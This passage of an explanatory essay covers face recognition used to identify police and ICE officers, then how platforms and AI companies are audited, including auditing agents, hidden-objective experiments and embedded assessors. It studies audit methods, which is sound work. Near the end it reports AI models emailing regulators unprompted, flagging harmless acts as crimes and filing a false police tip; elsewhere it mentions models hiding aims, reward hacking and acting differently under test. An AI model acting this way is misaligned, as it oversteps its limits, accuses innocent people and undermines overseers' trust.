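where (1 − f)^N is the chance that all N strangers stay below the threshold. Suppose that f is one in a million. With a gallery of 10,000 faces, P is about 1 percent. With 200 million faces, the expected number of false matches is f × N, or 200, and at least one is practically certain. To bring the chance back down to 1 percent, the operator would need a false-match rate of about one in 20 billion, and a threshold that strict would also reject many correct matches.

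The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration. Real rates depend on the program, the threshold and the quality of the picture, and the formula doesn't account for brothers who look alike. An app may also show only the few highest scores, so the user can't tell how many other people came close. But a match from a small gallery of plausible people is much better evidence than the same score from a gallery the size of a country. A police department identifying one of its own officers in a video can compare him with the 50 who were on duty that night, while an outsider without staff photos must search a far larger gallery.

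### Galleries that citizens can search

In 2025, Kyle McDonald, an artist and programmer, built a website that lets visitors compare a photo of an officer with more than 9,000 official headshots of Los Angeles police. If it finds a match, it shows the officer's name, badge number and, where available, salary, with a link to any misconduct record on a site run by a local activist group. McDonald told reporters that people deserved to know who was shooting at them even when officers covered their badges. The comparison runs on the visitor's device, so the site does not receive the photo.

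The headshots came from requests and lawsuits under California's public-records law. TRT World's *Face to badge* (2025) notes that they include retired officers and that the site rejects blurry pictures. At the illustrative rate, a gallery of this size would produce a false match for fewer than one stranger in a hundred. That low rate is reassuring only if the person pictured is a Los Angeles police officer. A federal agent at the same protest would not be in the gallery, so any match for him would be wrong. Neither Biometric Update nor TRT World reports a test of the site's accuracy.

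No comparable official set of photos exists for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. McDonald's earlier project, ICESpy, uses photos that self-described ICE employees had posted on LinkedIn by 2018. In lawsuits against several states, the Justice Department has cited ICESpy as a danger to officers. Maddy Varner of WIRED looked at a version of ICESpy's list and found just over 700 people, many of them lawyers and administrators. Only 66 had job titles related to deportation or immigration enforcement. ICE has since grown to 22,000 agents and officers, so even if all 66 still worked there, an agent picked at random would have a 0.3 percent chance of being on the list. During one week in the summer of 2026, the site's logs recorded 84 page views and two attempted matches, neither of which had any chance of succeeding.

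The ICE List, a website run by the Netherlands-based activist Dominick Skinner, has claimed more success. Skinner estimated in 2025 that he and his volunteers had used AI to identify at least 20 officials who wore masks during arrests, as Ng reported in *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* He said that about 60 percent of the results were wrong, and that volunteers checked the rest another way before the site published a name. ICE did not comment on whether the names were correct.

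By July 2026 he was more modest, telling WIRED that people had exaggerated the group's success with face recognition and that the group mostly did research by hand. That month the site helped identify an agent who had allegedly shot and killed a 25-year-old Colombian man in Maine. The site had asked local people for information, and two who were close to the agent came forward.

### Mobile Fortify

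The government's tool searches a far larger set of images. In May 2025, ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the border, began using a smartphone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at a face, and the app searches about 200 million images in several government databases. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs both agencies, keeps every photo for 15 years, with the location of the encounter. These details come from a complaint by people who had filmed immigration agents, as summarized in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). Michigan Public (2025) reports that, according to a DHS document journalists obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, people can't decline the scan and DHS keeps the photo even when there is no match.

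| Tool | Who searches | Size of gallery | Chance of a false match at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICESpy | Anyone | About 700 | 0.07% |
| Los Angeles police site | Anyone | More than 9,000 | About 0.9% |
| Mobile Fortify | Federal agents | About 200 million | Practically 100% |

The last column applies to a person who is not in the gallery and assumes the same false-match rate for all three, which is unlikely. A government program may well have a lower rate than an artist's website, but the rate would have to be thousands of times lower to make up for the size of the program's gallery, and the program has to work from pictures that agents take in the street. The record behind a correct match can also be wrong. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called some of the databases "notoriously error-filled" in Democracy Now!'s *ICE Agents Film Minnesota Protesters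 & Immigrants* (2026), and added that face recognition makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people.

Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that DHS had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. One of those scanned was a 20-year-old US citizen in Minnesota. Wessler, whose organization represents him, said that agents refused to look at his passport card, which would have proved his citizenship, and instead drove him seven miles to a federal building and insisted on scanning his face. They released him only after the scan, when he got them to look at the card. Wessler did not say that the app misidentified him.

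Police forces usually promise to treat a face recognition match only as a lead, but Jay Stanley of the ACLU points out that officers have broken that promise and jailed innocent people. In the known cases, nearly all of those people were Black. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let one such man's lawsuit proceed. A detective had allegedly relied on a match alone to accuse him of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)).

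A wrong match on a citizen's website can't put an officer in jail, which is a difference between the two kinds of tool, but it can lead a crowd to go after someone who has never worked for the government.

### An invented face in Minneapolis

At the start of 2026, thousands of ICE and CBP agents were in Minnesota for an operation. The city of Minneapolis estimated that they made 4,000 arrests. Mobile Fortify was integral to the operation, according to *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026). On January 7, a masked ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis.

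Within hours of the shooting, people on X had asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" the agent in a frame from a bystander's video. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* reports that Grok produced a clear picture of a man's bare face, which spread together with a name of unknown origin. At least two men with that name who had nothing to do with the shooting received a flood of abuse. One, a gun shop owner in another state, pointed out that he didn't work for ICE, wasn't in Minnesota and had far more hair than the man in the picture. The other was a newspaper publisher, whose paper suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign.

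The picture could have matched the agent's real face only by luck. Two men with the same eyes and forehead but different noses and chins would look identical behind the same mask, so a program cannot determine from the video which of them it shows. An image generator fills in the covered part with features that often go with such eyes in its training pictures, and another attempt may produce a different face. The result looks like a photograph because the generator draws the invented chin as sharply as the real eyes. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, who analyses digital images, told NPR that such enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details".

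Searching a gallery with a generated face adds a second error, because a high score then means only that some stranger resembles it. The visible part of a face carries information, which may explain why some of Skinner's searches succeeded, if they did. Better generators will make more convincing faces, but they can't recover what the camera didn't record. American police have made the same mistake. In 2019, researchers at Georgetown University's law school found departments running altered photos and artists' sketches through face recognition.

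Reporters instead found the agent's real name in records. Federal officials had said that a car dragged the same agent the year before, and court documents described such an incident during a traffic stop in a Minneapolis suburb. The *Minnesota Star Tribune*, NPR and others then published the name. Their evidence was better than the AI picture because it tied the agent to a specific event that officials had described independently. Others could also have checked the same court file and exposed a mistake.

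### What the bystanders' videos established

People arguing about the invented face already had much better evidence of what the agent had done. 404 Media counted at least four videos of the shooting. DHS had called it self-defence, saying Good tried to run agents over, and President Trump wrote that she had run the agent over. The videos show Good's car reversing, then moving forward while turning to the right. The agent fires from near its front left corner and again as it passes him, and he is still on his feet afterwards. The footage rules out the claim that she ran him over, but it does not settle whether the car touched him or what he believed in the second before he fired.

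On January 24, Border Patrol agents in Minneapolis killed Alex Pretti, a nurse who had been filming them. DHS said he had approached the agents with a handgun, and its officials labeled him a domestic terrorist almost immediately, as they had done with Good. Videos from several angles show him holding a phone, agents wrestling him to the ground, and one of them taking a gun from his waist before the first shot. Without the videos, the public would have had little evidence to dispute DHS's account.

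These videos were strong evidence partly because different people had recorded the same moments from different positions. The bystanders had to be close enough to film and willing to keep filming, but they did not need face recognition.

The government held evidence that the videos could not supply, such as the weapons, the agents' statements and the agents' own recordings. According to WIRED, federal officials refused for nearly half a year to give Minnesota's investigators evidence about the two deaths, until courts forced them to. The ICE officers who fatally shot two people in Maine and Texas in July were not wearing the body cameras that Congress had required.

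### Whether to name officers

Accountability in Bovens's sense requires a particular person or institution that can be questioned. If nobody outside an agency can tell which officer fired, the agency alone decides whether he has anything to answer for. Knowing an officer's name also lets outsiders look for a pattern, such as earlier complaints against him. After the ICE List identified the agent in the Maine shooting, someone who had been close to him told a newspaper that she had reported concerns about him to his military superiors. Readers could then ask how ICE had vetted him.

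Masks also help criminals pose as agents. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE personnel regularly mask their faces during enforcement operations* records a November 2025 FBI warning that people posing as ICE agents had committed robberies, kidnappings and sexual assaults in several states. The FBI urged agents to identify themselves. A woman who faces a masked man without a badge can't know whether running from him is a crime or a sensible precaution.

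Officers have reasons to object to being identified. An ICE spokesperson told Ng that masks were "for safety, not secrecy" and that lists of names threatened officers' lives. Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, has described protests outside his home and the publication of agents' addresses. Skinner says he publishes no addresses, but he concedes that a name is enough to find one, because American data brokers sell them cheaply. The danger extends to officers' children, who have used no force against anyone. Los Angeles released headshots of its officers, then sued to get them back because some of the officers worked undercover.

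It is unclear how often public face recognition tools have led to attacks on officers. The Justice Department gave no numbers in its complaints, and when WIRED asked the department for a case of a protester identifying an agent with ICESpy, it did not provide one. This lack of evidence makes ICESpy a poor argument for masks, but it doesn't show that agents are safe, since someone who means harm can use better tools and has no reason to report it.

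Even some critics of ICE dislike using AI to unmask its officers. A writer for Above the Law, who wants laws against masks, argued that opponents can't make things fair by seeking an unfair advantage of their own. Senator Gary Peters, who co-sponsored a bill to make immigration officers identify themselves, has serious concerns about face recognition whether police or activists use it. On the other side, Senator Marsha Blackburn opposes the public's use of the technology on ICE officers but supports its use by police. Her bill would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation.

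The case for naming an officer is strongest when he has used serious force, a document or witness confirms who he is, and the agency refuses to investigate. The case for publishing a list of everyone who works for ICE is much weaker, because it would include clerks and lawyers who have never arrested anybody. A face match alone doesn't justify naming anyone. If Skinner is right that 60 percent of matches are wrong, a site that published every match would name more strangers than agents.

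An identification number on the uniform could remove much of the need to guess who an officer is, while keeping officers' names from casual harassers. A witness could report the number to a court or complaints office, which would need the agency's list to find the name. Given how federal officials treated Minnesota's investigators, the number would be of little use unless an outside body had the legal power to demand the name and could enforce that demand.

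### Laws on masks and identification

Several states and cities have tried to ban masks for officers or require them to identify themselves, and the Trump administration has sued at least five states and Philadelphia over such laws. In its complaints against New York, Virginia, Connecticut, New Jersey and Philadelphia, the administration argues that people photograph officers and run the pictures through face recognition programs. WIRED's findings weaken the example of ICESpy, but the government's stronger argument is constitutional and does not depend on how well any website works.

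Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law, and states may not control how the federal government carries out its functions. In July 2026 a federal judge paused Philadelphia's law requiring agents on duty to unmask and display badges, because it likely interfered with federal operations (Law360's *Feds Win Bid To Pause Philly's ICE Agent Unmasking, ID Law*). The administration also won an injunction against Virginia's law. In September its lawyers told another judge that Connecticut could not impose rules on masks, identification or the use of force (Law360's *Connecticut Has 'No Ability' To Regulate ICE, Judge Told*).

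Illinois took a less direct route, with a law that still allows officers to wear masks. It lets people sue immigration officers for certain violations, and in deciding on punitive damages, a court may consider whether the officer wore a mask. In December 2025, the administration challenged this law too. Congress could avoid the conflict between state and federal power by setting rules for federal officers itself, as the bill that Peters co-sponsored would do.

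### What agents do with observers' names

Filming officials in public is usually legal. The federal appeals court that covers Maine has called it "a basic, vital, and well-established liberty", though officers may restrict filming that interferes with their work. But Schneier's warning about what an officer can do with a citizen's name applies here.

On January 23, 2026, social worker Colleen Fagan filmed immigration agents near Portland, Maine. One agent appeared to film her face and another her license plate. When she asked why, the second replied, "we have a nice little database", and told her she was now considered a domestic terrorist. Two days earlier, an agent had told another observer, Elinor Hilton, that she would go on a terrorist watchlist if she kept coming to such events and that agents would visit her house that night. Hilton slept elsewhere (Joffe-Block, 2026, *A new lawsuit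 alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers*).

The two women sued DHS in February. The department replied that it had no database of domestic terrorists. Its lawyers told the court that the agents' remarks were "empty threats" and contrary to policy, that searches had found neither woman in the agencies' databases, and that supervisors had reminded agents of the rules. On March 23 the judge refused to issue an emergency order. He wrote that the women had shown misconduct by a few agents, but not yet a policy or a database. He also found the order they wanted too vague, and agents would have had to recognize the two women to obey it. But he noticed that the government had carefully avoided denying that a database of observers existed.

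A letter Lyons sent to Congress in April explains part of that caution. He denied that ICE had a database of protesters, but wrote that it collected biographic and biometric information on people it reasonably suspected of breaking the law at protests. ICE treated this information as an official record even if agents did not arrest the person. *ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that civil liberties experts considered this the clearest official admission so far. Who ends up in these records depends largely on what agents regard as suspicious. A DHS spokeswoman had said in 2025 that filming ICE officers and posting the video online was "doxing", the publication of private details to expose someone to harassment. In December the attorney general listed doxing law enforcement as a form of domestic terrorism.

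Carly Williams and Xenia Pantos, a married couple in Maine, later joined the lawsuit. In January, Pantos was driving Williams's car and stopped for a few minutes to watch some agents. Hours later, a man who said he was from DHS phoned Williams and warned that people who did that were going on a watchlist. In March, the couple drove back from Quebec in Pantos's car, and a border officer questioned them about Williams's car.

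In October the observers asked for a new court order, citing testimony and documents from the government. According to Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), the agent who phoned Williams had created a record on her in an investigative database that led to the border stop. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, also uses the court records to trace how ICE's data can reach border officers. The motion also describes agents leading observers to the observers' homes. When one team reported doing this, the operation's command center answered, "Take em home." A DHS witness testified that agents were allowed to do this, and that threatening to label someone a domestic terrorist could be an appropriate technique.

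If the court accepts this account, it will be hard to argue that the problem was just a few agents breaking the rules. But this is the plaintiffs' reading of evidence that covers agents on only two of the 24 teams in Maine, and the government has asked the court to dismiss the case. The effect on the observers is clearer, since Williams and Pantos have stopped observing and Hilton does it less often and no longer in her own car. A threat can therefore reduce the number of people filming arrests even if there is no database behind it.

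Observers elsewhere describe similar treatment. In NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026), a woman who had followed an ICE vehicle recalls a masked agent calling her by her first name and reciting her home address. In July the privacy organization EPIC joined a group of observers in a lawsuit over surveillance and retaliation. *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed* (O'Neal, 2026) reports that in September a federal judge dismissed a Minnesota case about force against protesters and observers. Common Dreams' *ACLU Sues Over Secretive Trump Administration Effort to 'Unmask' Online ICE Critics* (2026) describes a November lawsuit alleging that the administration used grand jury subpoenas to identify people who criticized ICE anonymously online.

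On October 23, the *Portland Press Herald* asked the court to unseal evidence in the Maine lawsuit. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* reports that much of the material was sealed or heavily redacted, as were most of the government's reasons for keeping it secret.

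## Inspecting technology platforms and AI companies

Bystanders could film immigration agents because arrests happen in the street, but a technology company makes its decisions on its own servers. Its software chooses what hundreds of millions of people see, and each person sees only their own feed. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation against set standards. Auditability is whatever makes that evaluation possible, such as logs, documentation and traceable data. The company holds nearly all of these, so what inspectors can find out depends on how much access they get.

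### Auditing a platform from outside

The simplest way to audit a system is to send it many similar questions. To learn whether a chatbot favours its maker's products, an auditor can send it thousands of shopping questions and have a language model classify the answers. Asking more questions raises the chance of catching a rare fault. If a fault appears once in 1,000 conversations, 3,000 questions give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. But this assumes that the auditor's questions resemble the ones that trigger the fault. If a chatbot slanted its answers only for voters in one country during the week before an election, a test run from another country or at another time would miss it.

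Social media feeds are harder to test because they depend on what the user has watched before. Auditors therefore create programs that pose as users. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) describes 323 experiments with test accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each account first watched videos favoring one party, and the researchers then recorded what TikTok recommended. The accounts saw about 394,000 videos between April 30 and November 11, 2024, and language models did much of the labeling by topic and party.

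Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8 percent more recommendations matching their party than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more videos from the opposing party than Republican accounts did. The difference appeared in all three states and remained after the researchers controlled for likes, views and follower counts. Most of the difference came from videos attacking the opposing party.

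The comparison is good evidence of a skew because the accounts differed mainly in the videos they started with, but it doesn't show what caused the skew. Someone at TikTok may have intended it, or the software may have learned that certain attacks keep people watching. Only the company's internal records could show which. Programs also don't scroll as people do, so the size of the effect on real users is uncertain.

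Volunteers can share data from their own feeds with researchers. Researchers at New York University asked Facebook users to install a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw, along with details of how advertisers had targeted them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It cited privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but an official at the commission then wrote to Facebook's chief executive that the settlement didn't require disabling the accounts. The research depended on Facebook allowing it, even though the users had agreed to share their data.

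### Data that platforms hand over

CrowdTangle showed how useful a platform's cooperation could be and how easily the platform could withdraw it. The tool, which Facebook bought in 2016, let journalists and researchers see which public posts were attracting the most reactions. In 2020 Kevin Roose of The New York Times used it to publish daily lists of the most popular links on Facebook, and right-wing commentators often dominated them. Facebook objected that the lists measured reactions rather than how many people had seen a post. Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as view counts, but Meta does not give most news organizations access to it.

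The European Union has turned some of this access into a legal right. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers, including some at nonprofit groups, can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. Since October 29, 2025, they have also been able to apply for internal data, such as records of what the platform recommended:

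1. A researcher at a research organization proposes a study of a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections or to children's health. She applies to a national regulator, often Ireland's, because many platforms have their European headquarters there.
2. The regulator checks that she is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed her funding and can keep the data safe.
3. If she qualifies, the regulator sends the platform a formal request.
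4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides.

The researcher must publish her results free of charge. A newspaper reporter can't normally use the procedure, and it is too slow for a story about next month's election.

Platforms have resisted giving researchers access even to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. Facebook faced no comparable penalty when it shut out the New York researchers, so the law has made refusal more expensive.

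A legal right to data doesn't guarantee that the data is complete. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its US users. An Italian researcher had noticed the problem by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook had published. Test accounts and donated feeds remain useful even where Article 40 works well, because researchers can compare the official data with them.

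### Models that audit other models

An auditor of an AI company's models may need to examine millions of possible conversations. Automated agents conduct much of this examination. An auditor model invents a situation, such as an office in which the tested model handles the email, then plays the other people involved and adapts its approach to the tested model's answers. A third model reads the transcripts and scores them for behaviour such as deception, and people check a sample. Anthropic released Petri, a free tool of this kind, in October 2025.

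*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic had published that July, reported how well three earlier agents found faults that researchers had planted in models. The first agent investigated a model whose hidden aim was to exploit errors in the software that scores models' answers during training. It found the cause in 13 percent of its individual investigations, and the success rate rose to 42 percent when another program combined the results of many investigations. The second agent wrote tests that could tell a faulty model from a normal one for 88 percent of the faults. The third searched broadly for strange behaviour and identified it in seven of ten models instructed to behave oddly.

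An agent that finds a planted aim 42 percent of the time is well worth running, because it costs little and a person can check its findings. But if it finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the model is safe. Someone who gave a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, would also try harder to hide it than researchers who plant a fault for an exercise.

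*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which four teams of people looked for the same kind of hidden aim in a model. Three teams found it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal numbers or training data, so it could only talk to the model. Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps, but most outsiders have the same limited access as the team that failed.

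Anthropic also made both the auditors and the audited models in its tests. A model that judges a closely related model may overlook a fault they share, such as excusing the same kind of lie. Because Petri's code is public, outsiders can replace Claude with another company's model, though companies may restrict access to their strongest models. Outsiders can also look for problems the judge missed by reading transcripts it scored as harmless. Reading only the alarming transcripts would reveal its false alarms but not those omissions.

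### Comparing promises with conduct

Other outsiders work from what the companies publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their safety promises to the Biden administration. OpenAI did best, with 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the internal numbers someone would have to obtain to steal a model, was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, tracks changes to companies' safety policies, including unannounced ones.

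These trackers make it awkward for a company to drop a promise quietly, but they measure disclosure better than conduct. A company scores zero if it protects its model weights well but says nothing about it, and may score highly if it publishes an impressive policy and ignores it. Somebody has to inspect a company's internal practices to tell which kind it is.

### Assessors inside the companies

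Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing is too late and too narrow. Apollo is a research organization that tests whether models deceive their developers. It points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Safety also depends on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings, and nobody can test these by questioning the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught a 2026 incident involving the platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

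METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already gone further in a pilot. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to have embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with employee-like access. AI companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

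Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a six-member METR team had begun work. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages staff to talk to its members as they would to colleagues. The company compared the team to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

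OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16) announced agreements with four organizations. Depending on what each assessment needs, they get access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

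| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Redactions of confidential information; limits on using employees' statements |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
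| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Only this run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

The terms matter most when an assessor finds something the company would rather not publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI may redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells the team something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,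 quotes these conditions and welcomes the choice of assessors, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work for OpenAI.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that its access is not like an employee's. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December 2026. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will be able to read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. Transluce may ask for more access and will report what OpenAI granted or refused.

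The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because Apollo's main argument for embedding was that some of the worst dangers arise before release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can question OpenAI's managers about them, but voters, journalists and rival researchers must trust the committee to do so.

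### What METR could and couldn't publish

The first large result of this kind of access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on tests, computing power and staffing.

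METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

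Outsiders can't check much of this. The assessment had begun in August, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader power than it described in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

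METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic, over the assessment of the danger from automated research in the company's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An assessor that existed only to reassure the public would hardly have published that finding, although METR has no power to make Anthropic act on it.

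Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence and argue about it. If she is right, redacting evidence does more harm here than in a bank audit, where readers know what the auditor did. Structured transparency would help only once people agreed on what question to answer.

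### How independent the assessors are

The obvious concern is whether inspectors take money from the companies they inspect. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study but used the company's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

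Anthropic pays its other main assessor, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. She notes that Anthropic would prefer funding from governments or a common pool, and that neither exists yet. Accenture has a strong reason to soften its criticism because it has a billion-dollar programme and a large commercial relationship to protect. Its findings may still be right, but readers have less reason to trust favourable ones.

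Personal ties are harder to remove. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR is too small for the job. But few people understand these models, and many of them know each other, so a strict rule against such ties would exclude much of the expertise.

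Gyges's better objection is that METR's authority comes from Anthropic, which can revoke it. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because their authority comes from the law, but an AI company can let an agreement expire, refuse further access or choose a more lenient assessor next year. The assessor's right to publish refusals gives the company some reason not to, because the public would notice. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

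*Algorithms under scrutiny*, from HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, argues for independent AI observatories, which monitor systems in use and publish what they find. Observatories don't need a company's invitation, and the company can't suppress their findings. But many have precarious budgets, depend on governments or companies for money, and have no enforcement powers. HIIG wants arm's-length funding and a legal duty on companies to provide data. For AI companies, a law could give assessors like METR a right of entry and let a regulator, rather than the company, settle disputes over redactions. That would improve the assessors' independence more than any change to their current contracts.

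### Employees who speak up

An employee may already have information that an assessor would have to request. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. She gave them to journalists and to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules protect people who report possible securities violations.

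Employees of AI companies may see a danger that doesn't involve breaking any law. In 2024 a group of current and former staff, mostly from OpenAI, wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary whistleblower protection didn't cover such cases. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing their shares in the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

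California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities, or a manager with power to act, of a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An accountant who learned that executives were giving a politician secret control over a model might have to rely on other laws for protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 that would also protect contractors. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules extend to breaches of the AI Act from August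 2026.

These laws offer a remedy after a company has retaliated, and a lawsuit can take years. Embedded assessors could give employees someone safer to tell first, but at OpenAI, the rule on confirming employees' statements limits what Apollo can do with a tip that no documents support.

### Should an AI system report wrongdoing?

The best argument for letting AI systems alert someone to a crime is that fewer people will be in a position to notice and report one if AI takes over the work of accountants, engineers and officials. In an AI-enabled coup, the software that carries out the orders might be the only source of evidence outside the small group in charge.

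Anthropic found in 2025 that one of its models, Claude Opus 4, would report apparent wrongdoing without being asked to. In its published safety tests, the company put the model in fictional workplaces with evidence of serious wrongdoing, gave it tools such as email, and told it to act boldly, which it often did. In one test, it found signs of falsified clinical trial data and emailed federal regulators. Anthropic had not set out to build this behaviour and advised customers to be careful about instructing the model to act boldly.

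The Petri tests later that year showed why a model's judgment might be a poor basis for an accusation. Some models tried to report companies even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as pouring clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the models were responding more to the pattern of a whistleblowing story than to the harm involved. Someone could exploit this by planting a fake memo in a rival's files.

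Even a small error rate would matter. If a model handled ten million business tasks a day and made a false report in one of every 100,000, it would accuse 100 innocent people or companies daily. Police and regulators would soon ignore its reports, including the true ones.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had acted on real websites during tests and internal work. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Although the model wasn't exposing an employer, the police had received an allegation with no witness they could question, and Anthropic didn't know its model had made it.

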